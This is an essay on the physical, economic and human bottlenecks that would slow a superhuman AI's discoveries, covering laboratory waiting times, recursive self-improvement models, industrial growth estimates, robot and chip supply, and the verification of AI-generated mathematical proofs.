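Non-compressible time is the part of a project that no added intelligence or equipment can shorten, such as the time a tumour takes to grow in a mouse. Hebenstreit and colleagues give the example of a 36-month project, about the length of a PhD. Intellectual work, such as reading, planning and analysis, takes 24 months, and laboratory work takes 12, including three months of biological waiting. If AI doubles the speed of everything except the waiting, the project takes 12 + 4.5 + 3 = 19.5 months. For highly advanced AI,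 they assume that intellectual work becomes 100 times as fast and the compressible laboratory work 25 times as fast, so the project takes 0.24 + 0.36 + 3 = 3.6 months, a tenth of the original time.

However intelligent the AI, the project cannot take less than three months because of biological waiting, which was 8 percent of the original project and is 83 percent of the accelerated one. Making the AI a thousand times more capable would save only the remaining 0.6 months. If AI sped up only the intellectual work, even by a factor of 100, the project would still take about a year, so faster thinking helps much more when the laboratory can also be automated.

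The speed-ups are optimistic. Hebenstreit and colleagues collected 20 figures from 16 publications and chose values from the upper part of the range for their advanced AI. One system wrote encyclopedia-style articles in eight minutes, where human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. A robotic chemist carried out 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as a person working by hand. Such figures tend to come from a single well-chosen task under good conditions, but a whole project includes checking whatever the AI proposes. Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and that researchers probably publish their most impressive results.

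The three-month constant is also only an assumption, and it is much too low for some questions. One scientist Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted pointed out that a study of what happens three months after a treatment takes at least three months. A study of whether a drug adds ten years to human life would take decades, so Kelly seems to be right about his example of ageing.

An AI could still shorten the wait by finding something quicker to measure. It might find a chemical marker in the blood that changes within days of treatment and predicts the effect that appears months later. Researchers would have to confirm the prediction in at least one full-length study, unless old studies had stored suitable blood samples. They could then use the quick test for later drugs of the same kind. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately leave out changes of method like this one, or like replacing animal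 experiments with computer simulation, because they wanted estimates for research as scientists do it now. Their three months is therefore the minimum for a given method, and a new method could be faster.

Some of the delay is a result of human choices. Ethics approval takes between 50 and 138 days on average. One study the paper cites found that peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours on a paper in each round. Automated checks could cut most of this time if institutions agreed, and an AI with its own laboratory could rely on its measurements without waiting for a journal to approve them. But experiments on people need volunteers as well as permission.

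Hebenstreit and colleagues also surveyed eight biomedical researchers who had led projects published in major journals. Their own projects had taken 72 months on average, twice as long as the example. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked them to imagine that everyone involved in research, including reviewers and ethics committees, had access to highly capable AI, and to judge the assumed speed-ups. All seven who answered the question on designing experiments thought a factor of 100 was too high, and seven of the eight thought a factor of 25 was too high for carrying them out. The researchers found large speed-ups more believable for paperwork, such as preparing manuscripts.

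The researchers then rated twelve factors that might keep research from speeding up that much. Two called assimilation by the scientific community a moderate limit, four a major limit and two a crucial one. This result matters more than any other in the survey for the argument from prematurity. According to the paper's abstract, all the experts identified the assimilation of "new tools" as a critical bottleneck, but the survey question was about how fast scientists can "absorb, verify, conceptually integrate, and build upon a vastly increased volume of findings". Having more results than scientists can absorb is a problem for the understanding step as much as for the evidence step. Even if the AI ran every test itself, people would still need time to take in what it had found.

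Eight people are too few to establish how scientists see the matter, and these eight had seen the figures of 100 and 25 before they were asked what might stand in the way. "Critical" is also rather strong for a factor that two of them considered moderate. The survey does show that people with experience of whole projects did not expect biology to be the only thing holding research back.

### Whether a century of progress could fit into a decade

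MacAskill and Moorhouse think that advanced AI would probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. They start from a standard economic model in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to

*S*⁰·⁷⁵ / *A*²·⁴

where *S* is total research effort and *A* is the level of technology already reached. The exponent 0.75 allows for duplication, since researchers who work at the same time partly repeat one another's work. The division by *A*²·⁴ allows for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

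Progress ten times as fast as today would immediately require about 21.5 times the research effort, because 21.5⁰·⁷⁵ is about 10. Effort would then have to grow by 40 percent a year, ten times its present rate of 4 percent, to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. Ten years of such growth would multiply effort by 29, for a total increase of about 620 times. In the conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year after it matches that of human researchers, which is about ten-million-fold in a decade. The model then gives more than 300 years of progress.

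The calculation treats research as thinking, but MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that research also needs physical labour and equipment, and that some experiments have to run one after another. They reply that overall progress is an average over all fields, so the slowest field cannot hold it back. Even with no progress in medicine or high-energy physics, they argue, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields such as computational biology could add up to a century's worth. An enormous amount of extra thinking would also bring theoretical advances in fields that depend on experiments.

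A footnote in their paper shows that the estimate depends heavily on the model. If extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel, so that progress grows only with the logarithm of research effort, a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress about 13 times as fast. This is just above the tenfold threshold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The authors concede that in this version "the case no longer seems clear".

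The reply about averages addresses how much progress there would be in total, but not what kinds. MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples from the past century are quantum theory, penicillin, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons, transistors and high-yield crops, nearly all of which took physical experiments or large-scale testing. A decade of spectacular progress in mathematics and software might match that century by some measure, but it would be a very different kind of progress and would do little for a patient who needs a new drug or an AI that needs a new material.

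Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar estimate for biology, where experiments are unavoidable, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He also lists factors that would limit it, starting with the time that physical processes take, such as the growth of cells and animals. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few accelerator results to choose between their many ideas. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Legal limits and human reluctance rule out some actions, and the laws of physics rule out others. He thinks these factors would slow an AI badly at first, but that it would find ways around many of them over time, for example by using cell cultures for experiments that researchers now do in live animals.

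Amodei's best evidence is that some discoveries could have been made much earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but it took about 25 more years for anyone to realise that it could be used to edit genes. Some of that delay may have been because researchers also had to learn how the system works. Still, a reader who knew the whole literature might have seen the possibility years earlier, and an AI could search existing knowledge for similar missed possibilities. These discoveries would come quickly, but their number is limited by how many possibilities people have missed.

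*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) offers another explanation for the length of Amodei's estimate. Liang argues that compressing a century of progress takes years rather than months because major insights depend on one another, and adding workers does not shorten a chain of dependent steps. Amdahl's law describes the same limit in computing, where the part of a program that must run in sequence limits the speed of the whole, however many processors share the rest. The formula of Hebenstreit and colleagues has the same structure. Liang's model covers the human effort needed to direct AI and explicitly excludes an AI that pursues its own goals, so we can learn little from it about a superhuman AI. But the argument about dependent steps still applies whenever each step is a physical test.

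The three estimates are all about ten times the present speed, but they don't confirm one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse set out to test a tenfold threshold, and Hebenstreit and colleagues get their figure by assuming that three of 36 months are biological waiting. With six months of waiting and their other assumptions unchanged, their project would be about five and a half times as fast. Nobody has measured well how much research time overall can't be compressed, and the answer surely differs between fields.

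### What automated laboratories can do

An AI can get evidence for itself only if it can carry out experiments, many of which robots already do. Hebenstreit and colleagues note that the gains in automated laboratories come mainly from running many samples at once and working around the clock, and much less from doing each step faster. Such laboratories therefore suit an AI with many independent questions much better than one with a single question that requires a long sequence of tests.

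In one protein-engineering project they describe, an AI chose which protein variants to make, and an automated laboratory made and tested them. The work took six months, including shipping delays. The researchers thought that better planning would have cut this to two months, and that continuous operation could at best have cut it to one or two weeks. Most of the delay therefore came from neither thinking nor biology, which suggests that poor organisation accounts for much of what looks like a limit on experiments today.

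By 2026 laboratories were also letting AI systems help choose the next experiment. DeBardeleben describes "closed-loop" laboratories, in which AI agents propose an experiment, control the instruments within approved limits, analyse the result and decide what to measure next. The Yale experiment with Claude is a small example. DeBardeleben thinks such laboratories work best where researchers can standardise the samples, procedures and instruments. They help much less where an observation is unique, or where it needs fieldwork or a large facility such as a particle accelerator. Hebenstreit and colleagues report other problems with remotely operated laboratories, including equipment faults that are hard to fix from a distance and too little flexibility for exploratory research.

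People still decide what gets laboratory time in many of these projects. Google's Co-Scientist has proposed new uses for existing drugs and new targets for treatment, but experts chose which proposals to test. In DeBardeleben's hypothetical example, AI agents generate 10,000 candidate compositions for a material that must survive extreme heat or radiation. Simulations reduce them to 40, the programme picks six to make, and only two fit into the instrument's schedule. Generating more candidates would not make room for a third, so the choice of what to test matters, whoever makes it.

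DeBardeleben anticipates and accepts the objection that capable agents would also become better at choosing and interpreting experiments, but the missing measurements would remain. A superhuman AI would choose excellent experiments for both places on the schedule. To get a third place, it would have to build another instrument or persuade someone else to build one. Even then, some evidence would have to wait for natural events, such as the eclipse that Eddington and Dyson used.

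It can be hard to tell who supplied the evidence for a discovery that an AI took part in. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026). The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI Really Make a Scientific Discovery on Its Own?* (2026), that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude was able to reason from years of other people's laboratory work. The episode would then be an example of an AI drawing conclusions from existing evidence, which is useful, but we would learn little from it about whether an AI can obtain evidence that nobody has.

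### Fields where every test runs on a computer

These delays don't apply when a computer can do the test. The degree–diameter problem, for example, is to find the largest network in which no point has more than a given number of connections and every point can reach every other within a given number of steps. A program can easily check a candidate network exactly by counting the connections and steps. Mathematicians keep a public table of the largest known networks for 126 combinations of connection limit and step limit.

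DeBardeleben found that contributors to this long-standing table replaced records 192 times between the start of 2026 and 7 October, in 80 of its 126 cells. None of these changes had to wait for laboratory work. The increase in replacements coincided with the arrival of AI systems for this kind of search, but he warns that the table's history is incomplete and that the count does not prove that AI caused the increase.

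Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has a language model propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Volker Strassen's method for that case in 56 years. An AI can also write mathematical proofs that software checks line by line, but people then have to make sense of them.

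In Luuk's terms, the time per test in mathematics and software is close to zero. An AI far ahead of humanity could therefore run a long chain of tests, each depending on the last, in the time a biologist takes to grow one culture. The evidence step would hardly delay it in these fields, and its results would pile up at the later steps instead.

AI research partly belongs to these fields, since its experiments run on computers. DeBardeleben cites OpenAI's own figures that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every human workday, and that the number of experiments per active experimenter had reached a record. OpenAI calls the measurements preliminary. More computing power may explain some of the increase in experiments, and more experiments do not necessarily mean more progress. An AI working to improve AI would still have to wait for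 its experiments to finish, but its owners could buy more computing time as long as someone could make the chips and supply the power.

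## Whether the AI could make the missing tools and factories

Even a discovery that experiments have confirmed may have no effect until someone makes the tools it depends on. Industrial robot arms, for example, have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century (Binder 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*). But they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance, at great expense. General-purpose robots had to wait for software that could control the arms as a person would.

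An AI could make that missing tool itself, because the tool is software. If the tool is a furnace or a microscope, someone has to build it, perhaps with machines that do not exist yet either.

### Tools made of software

A working program is already the finished product. Copying it costs almost nothing, and it runs on computers that people already own. An AI that lacks a program can write, test and use it without waiting for a factory.

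AI developers say their models already do much of this work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

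Anthropic also gives each new model the same code, which trains a small AI system, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These results are also self-reported. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much waste the original code contains, so the result does not mean that real training runs became 52 times as fast. Comparing the models is more informative, since they all started from the same code.

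The models are less good at deciding what to work on. Anthropic asked its models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Anthropic also found that people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so review became the new bottleneck.

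OpenAI's researchers increasingly rely on such tools. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes a chart from the company in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. The chart shows how much the researchers use the agents, but it is little evidence of how much faster their research goes.

### Whether better software speeds up its own improvement

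If AI systems write the software that produces better AI systems, progress might speed up without any help from outside. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this self-sustaining acceleration: AI progress that gets faster even if the developer adds no researchers and no computing power. They find that it depends on the product of three quantities:

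(efficiency gained from research effort) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

"Efficiency" is how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. The second quantity is the hardest to measure, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate the other two and calculate how large it would have to be.

Suppose researchers make training 1 percent more efficient. By the paper's estimates, this raises the next model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, by about 0.065 points. If each point made research 9 percent more productive, research effort, and in turn training efficiency, would rise by about 0.6 percent. The next round would add about 0.35 percent, and the gains would soon die out. They would keep going only if each point made research about 15 percent more productive.

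The 9 percent figure is based on a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. The gain would have had to be about ninefold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself.

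They also think it is getting stronger, and an average over more than a year could hide a higher value at the end. Two of the same researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper shows that the published figures do not yet add up to such an acceleration. It is weak evidence about a superhuman AI, which would by definition contribute far more to research than Claude Opus 4.8.

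Even a strong feedback loop could die out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, because many researchers think agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. Amdahl's law also limits the gains, because if AI makes one of two equally long steps almost instantaneous, the whole process is only about twice as fast.

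Software can also need complementary hardware. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is computing power. Let *T* be 100. Raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing, because the better algorithms need more computing power than anyone has. There is some evidence that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs, although this may be because developers kept building larger machines and so looked for algorithms to suit them. If the extreme case were close to the truth, an AI would soon need more chips to improve itself any further.

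If AI helps the economy grow, the larger economy might produce more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this by letting higher output fund more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of other sectors makes growth explosive within six years. This is much slower than the takeoff within days that Bostrom described, and it depends on the rest of the economy building what the software needs.

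### A chain of prerequisites

Physical tools take longer to make because they often need other tools first. Suppose a superhuman AI discovers a new heat-resistant material. Making it requires a new instrument to control how its crystals grow, and that instrument needs parts that no existing factory can produce.

| Step (invented example) | Months | Can start after |
|---|---|---|
| A. Design the instrument and the factories | 1 | – |
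| B. Build a factory for the instrument's parts | 10 | A |
| C. Make the parts and assemble the instrument | 4 | B |
| D. Work out how to grow the material | 6 | C |
| E. Build a plant for mass production | 9 | A |
| F. Open a supply of a rare metal | 8 | A |
| G. Produce the first batch | 3 | D, E and F |

A single crew doing the steps one at a time would need 41 months. With enough crews to start every step as early as possible, the plant is ready in month 10 and the metal in month 9, but both go unused until step D ends in month 21. The first batch arrives in month 24. As with dependent tests, parallel work cannot make the project shorter than its longest chain of dependent steps, here A–B–C–D–G.

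If human engineers took 12 months to do the design, the whole project would take 35 months. The AI's faster thinking saves 11 of those months, a little under a third. Designing everything instantly would save only one more month.

An AI might do much better by changing the chain of steps. Suppose it found a way to grow the material with an existing instrument, which made steps B and C unnecessary. Step D would end in month 7, but the plant would still not be ready until month 10, and the first batch would arrive in month 13. The AI would have removed 14 months of work but saved only 11, because production would then have to wait for the plant. To save more time, it would have to speed up the plant's construction.

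The example also assumes that everything works the first time. Real projects lose time to mistakes, and if the instrument failed and the crew had to reassemble it, the first batch would arrive four months later. An AI might save more time by making fewer mistakes than by designing faster. It could also build several versions of the instrument at once, so that one failure did not hold up the rest. But step D is an experiment, and some of its six months may be non-compressible time.

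Step B is realistic for a fast builder. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that Tesla's factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to its first trial cars in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is about the best China could do with unlimited money, although new factories there usually take 10 to 12 months. Comparable projects take two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant in the United States takes 6 to 10 months. Building a whole industry takes longer, even in an emergency. The United States needed four years to create a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing during the Second World War.

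All these projects had human managers, and Denain and Rivière deliberately do not model what a superintelligent manager could do. Some of the difference between China and the West presumably comes from permits and working practices, which suggests that two years is far above the physical minimum. Nobody knows how far below six months a superhuman planner with many robots could get the time.

### The argument for an industrial explosion

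The length of the chain determines when the first batch arrives. Production could then grow slowly or very fast, and several writers expect it to grow extremely fast once machines can do all the work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that an intelligence explosion would probably lead to explosive industrial growth.

The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Binder uses the 2017 edition, which covers 402 industries, to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and its output went into making more machines. He finds that the economy would double roughly every year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction time.

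Such growth is impossible today because a new factory is useless without workers, and nobody can manufacture workers. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could make workers, it would pay to invest far more. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour. It earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

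An economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months. A longer analysis by the same method, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, also finds a doubling time of about a year, or around two years if people save at moderate rates. It reports that this agrees with earlier estimates that assume full automation, including one by Davidson and Hadshar (2025).

Binder also answers the objection that machines could not do every task. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. By then, he thinks, someone would probably have automated the last task. His argument holds only if the freed workers can do the remaining task, which is doubtful if it needs years of training.

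Binder assumes no new technology, which makes his estimate of growth cautious but also limits what it can show about an AI's discoveries. The tables describe only how to make goods that American industry made in 2017, and the instrument in the example above is not one of them. An industrial explosion would give the AI an enormous supply of ordinary machines, so it could build factories faster and try more designs at once, but it would still have to make each new tool before it could make the next.

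### Robots, energy, minerals and chips

Growth of 100 percent a year would also have had to start from a small base in 2026. Binder accepts that today's economy has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make more. He expects overall production to take several years to double for the first time.

Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots the world could be making by the end of 2030 if demand suddenly became enormous at the end of 2027.

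| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Yearly output by end of 2030, clearly achievable | Yearly output by end of 2030, harder but plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The doubling time for humanoids is an unreliable guide, because the starting number is tiny and buyers mostly want the robots for research or marketing. The main physical limit is the supply of precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so there are enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any. Denain and Rivière expect manufacturers to expand the supply,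 since reducers need far less precision than computer chips.

Binder's forecast of tens of millions of robots within a few years seems to conflict with these figures, but he counts robots of every kind, including factory arms and self-driving excavators. Denain and Rivière also leave out robots that build other robots. The larger difference is in how production grows afterwards. If the world made 10 million humanoids in one year and output doubled every year after that, the total would pass a billion in the seventh year. So an industrial explosion could happen and still take a decade to transform the world, and a particular tool could be missing for much of that time.

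Energy would grow more slowly than robots at first. Electricity generation is already a large industry that needs a lot of equipment, and Binder expects it to take about four years to double and another two to double again. He thinks oil is the only resource that would really run short. An economy that avoided fossil fuels because of the climate would have to build solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead, and would take closer to two years than one to double.

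Binder argues that minerals would not stop the growth, because mining is only about 1 percent of output and the economy could afford to pay much more for it. This shows that the economy could pay for new mines, but not that it could open them quickly. Suppose a mine takes three years to open. An economy that doubles every year will need eight times as many mines by then, and it can keep itself supplied if it starts them three years ahead. That works once growth is under way, but at the beginning nobody has started the extra mines, so the first three years depend on existing ones.

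The same goes for chips. Binder finds that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would barely affect the growth rate. But their cost matters less here than how soon someone could build more chip factories, which need clean rooms and tolerances measured in nanometres. Some people who expect rapid growth think advanced chips would be the hardest thing to double every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year. The industry was spending heavily during that growth, and we can't tell from it how long the pace could last.

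People can also block construction. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States. Binder replies that regulation in one place would move construction to another, because the profits would be so large. He may be right about the world as a whole, but having to move would still delay the AI.

Epoch AI, the institute that published Denain and Rivière's estimates, says that almost nobody is working out in detail what would hold back a superintelligence in the physical world. Most existing work treats the question as one about economic growth, as Binder partly does by measuring total output. We can't tell from total output how long a superhuman AI would take to make one specific thing that has never existed, which is what matters for a premature discovery.

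### Manual skill as a missing tool

Some of the missing tools are skills. Scientists running an experiment have to notice when an instrument is behaving oddly and judge whether a sample is typical. DeBardeleben argues that this judgement is hard to separate from the work itself. People acquire it through practice and cannot put much of it into words, so an AI that knew everything in the published literature might still lack it.

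There is little evidence on whether AI can supply such skill by giving instructions. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices did biology laboratory work, some with help from mid-2025 language models and some without. The two groups did not differ significantly on the trial's main outcome. The trial cannot exclude a modest benefit, and models have improved a great deal since. As of October 2026, no such trial with 2026 models was known.

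Novices are also the hardest people to help. A superhuman AI could hire experienced technicians, who would only need to be told what to make. It could also control machines directly. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and Binder takes this as proof that a machine can do skilled work if something competent controls it. By 2026 AI systems could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with simple grippers, which is impressive progress but still far from delicate laboratory work.

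Binder thinks that AI will need less dexterity than people do, because engineers can redesign tools to fit a robot arm. This should work well in mass production, but it is less likely to help with a new instrument, which someone usually builds by hand before there is a standard way to make it. A robot with hands good enough for that would need more of the components that are already scarce. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that such hands could at least triple the number of reducers per robot.

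## Whether people could absorb results they cannot follow

Even if a superhuman AI made something that works, people might not understand why it works. How long this would delay them depends on whether they want to know that the result is correct, understand why it is correct, or use it. People often manage one of these without the others.

Mathematicians could follow the strategy of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture but could not be certain the proof was correct. The conjecture concerns the densest way to pack spheres, and the proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with a great deal of computer calculation. According to The Indian Express, the referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify the proof as a whole after years of review, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it. In 2026 mathematicians had the opposite problem, because computers had checked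 several important proofs that hardly anyone understood.

### What a computer can check

In formal verification, someone writes a statement and its proof in a language so strict that a program can check every step. The best-known language of this kind is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. A small part of the program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

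One example is the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. A whole number *n* is even if *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*. If the two numbers are 2*k* and 2*m*, their sum is 2(*k* + *m*), and *k* + *m* is a whole number, so the sum is even. Given the definition, the claim and these steps, the kernel can confirm that nothing is missing, however careful or honest the proof's author was.

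Now suppose the definition mistakenly lets *k* be any real number. Then 3 is even, because 3 = 2 × 1.5, and so is every other whole number. The kernel still correctly accepts the theorem, but the theorem is no longer about even numbers. Only someone who reads the definition and knows what "even" should mean will notice the error.

For some problems, people can read the formal statement of a theorem and check that it is the right one in a minute. In August 2026 a small team at Anthropic set Claude to translate the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Claude produced 13 million lines of code in eleven days. Anthropic says the only code people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem, which anyone can compare with what Fermat claimed.

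Other problems need many definitions before anyone can state them. In January 2026, users of the discussion forum Lean Zulip (2026) discussed a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. The claim relied on an existing Lean version of the problem. One user, Tomas Skrivan, remembered that version as mostly AI-generated and full of issues, and after looking at it he thought it was wrong. If he was right, even a correct proof of that version would not have solved the problem.

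A computer could also check the statement by comparing it with a second formal statement, but then somebody would have to check the second one. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that a person must eventually judge, without help, that a formal object means what mathematicians mean, and that this judgement matters more as the rest becomes automatic. The judgement would usually be manageable if a superhuman AI answered questions that people had already asked. But if it invented new concepts and proved theorems about them, people would have to learn the concepts before they knew what it had proved.

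The length of a Lean file is a poor guide to how hard the proof is to follow. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* gives the example of an OpenAI model's solution to the unit distance problem, Paul Erdős's question about points in the plane. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it used a deep earlier result that nobody had yet put into Lean.

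Formalising a proof also takes much less work than it used to. Hales's formalisation took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. An AI that can do such work in days can give people results that are already checked, which removes much of the delay in the evidence step for mathematics.

### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the speed of a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each for this problem and six others. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to put it into Lean and verify it. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

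The Clay Institute's official problem has four versions, and a proof of any one counts. In the version the agents proved, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026), an independent paper, describes OpenAI's Lean theorem in the same way, so the formal statement seems to answer the official question. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming that the fluid can break down with no outside force at all. This claim is stronger, but its proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released.

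*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares OpenAI's written proof with its Lean version and finds that lemmas in the code often need stronger assumptions than those in the text, for example about the derivatives of the functions involved. Those lemmas therefore prove less than the text claims. The code may still be a correct proof of the final theorem while the text contains steps that no computer has checked. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to understand the result, because the text is the part that people can read.

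According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the *Annals of Mathematics* considers computer-assisted proofs of exceptionally important theorems only if referees check the human part in the traditional way and an interested person can readily check what the code does. Under that rule, people would still have to read OpenAI's 166 pages.

Experts at least knew where to start. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to two Spanish researchers, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who built a breakdown out of an infinite sequence of layers, each harmless alone. Their construction needed an outside force that was not smooth, and OpenAI's agents found a way to make it smooth. The result was not premature by Stent's criterion, because it was the next step in an existing research programme.

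OpenAI's next release was much harder to absorb. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, on subjects from algebraic geometry to number theory. DeBardeleben reports that an unreleased model produced them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 open problems, and that the average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error in one had invalidated its argument and a construction that the other two used. The company revised fourteen others, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Of the 719 that remained, 300 (about 42 percent) had a Lean proof of their main result, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that share at the end of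 November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He worried mainly about those without a Lean proof.

Many of them were also badly written. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Another mathematician, Melissa Lee, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. OpenAI described the collection as raw research data.

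If each of the 719 manuscripts took one specialist a month to read, one person would need about 60 years to read them all. More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement criticising how OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes result, and if that many people shared the reading, each would need less than three days. If a better AI released a hundred times as many manuscripts, each reader would need about nine months, and another batch would presumably have arrived by then.

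In practice nobody can share the work out evenly, because only a few people can read any one manuscript. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and found only one with a Lean proof. Lean cannot judge whether a result is relevant. The biomedical researchers surveyed by Hebenstreit and colleagues expected a similar backlog in their field.

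### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 is about the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at infinitely many points. Some of these are easy to describe, and the hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly ½. If it is true, the best-known formula for estimating how many primes there are up to *x* can never be far wrong. Mathematicians worked out decades ago that the error would then be less than

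√*x* × ln *x* / 8π

once *x* is larger than a few thousand. Up to a trillion, the formula gives about 37.6 billion primes, and the error would have to be below about 1.1 million. The actual error is 38,262.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. News reports often describe the proof as 250,000 pages long. That figure comes from a footnote in which, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), Alpöge says he passed 250,000 pages when he tried to write the proof out in prose. He decided not to publish what he called a "massive unreadable travesty".

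Reports also differ on what he claims to have proved. TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem* quotes the note, in which he claims to have proved the ordinary hypothesis and says that the method also settles the generalised one. Some articles mention only the generalised version, which includes the ordinary one. The generalised hypothesis extends the same claim to a family of related functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, .... He expects the extended hypothesis, which covers a further family, to follow "with more time".

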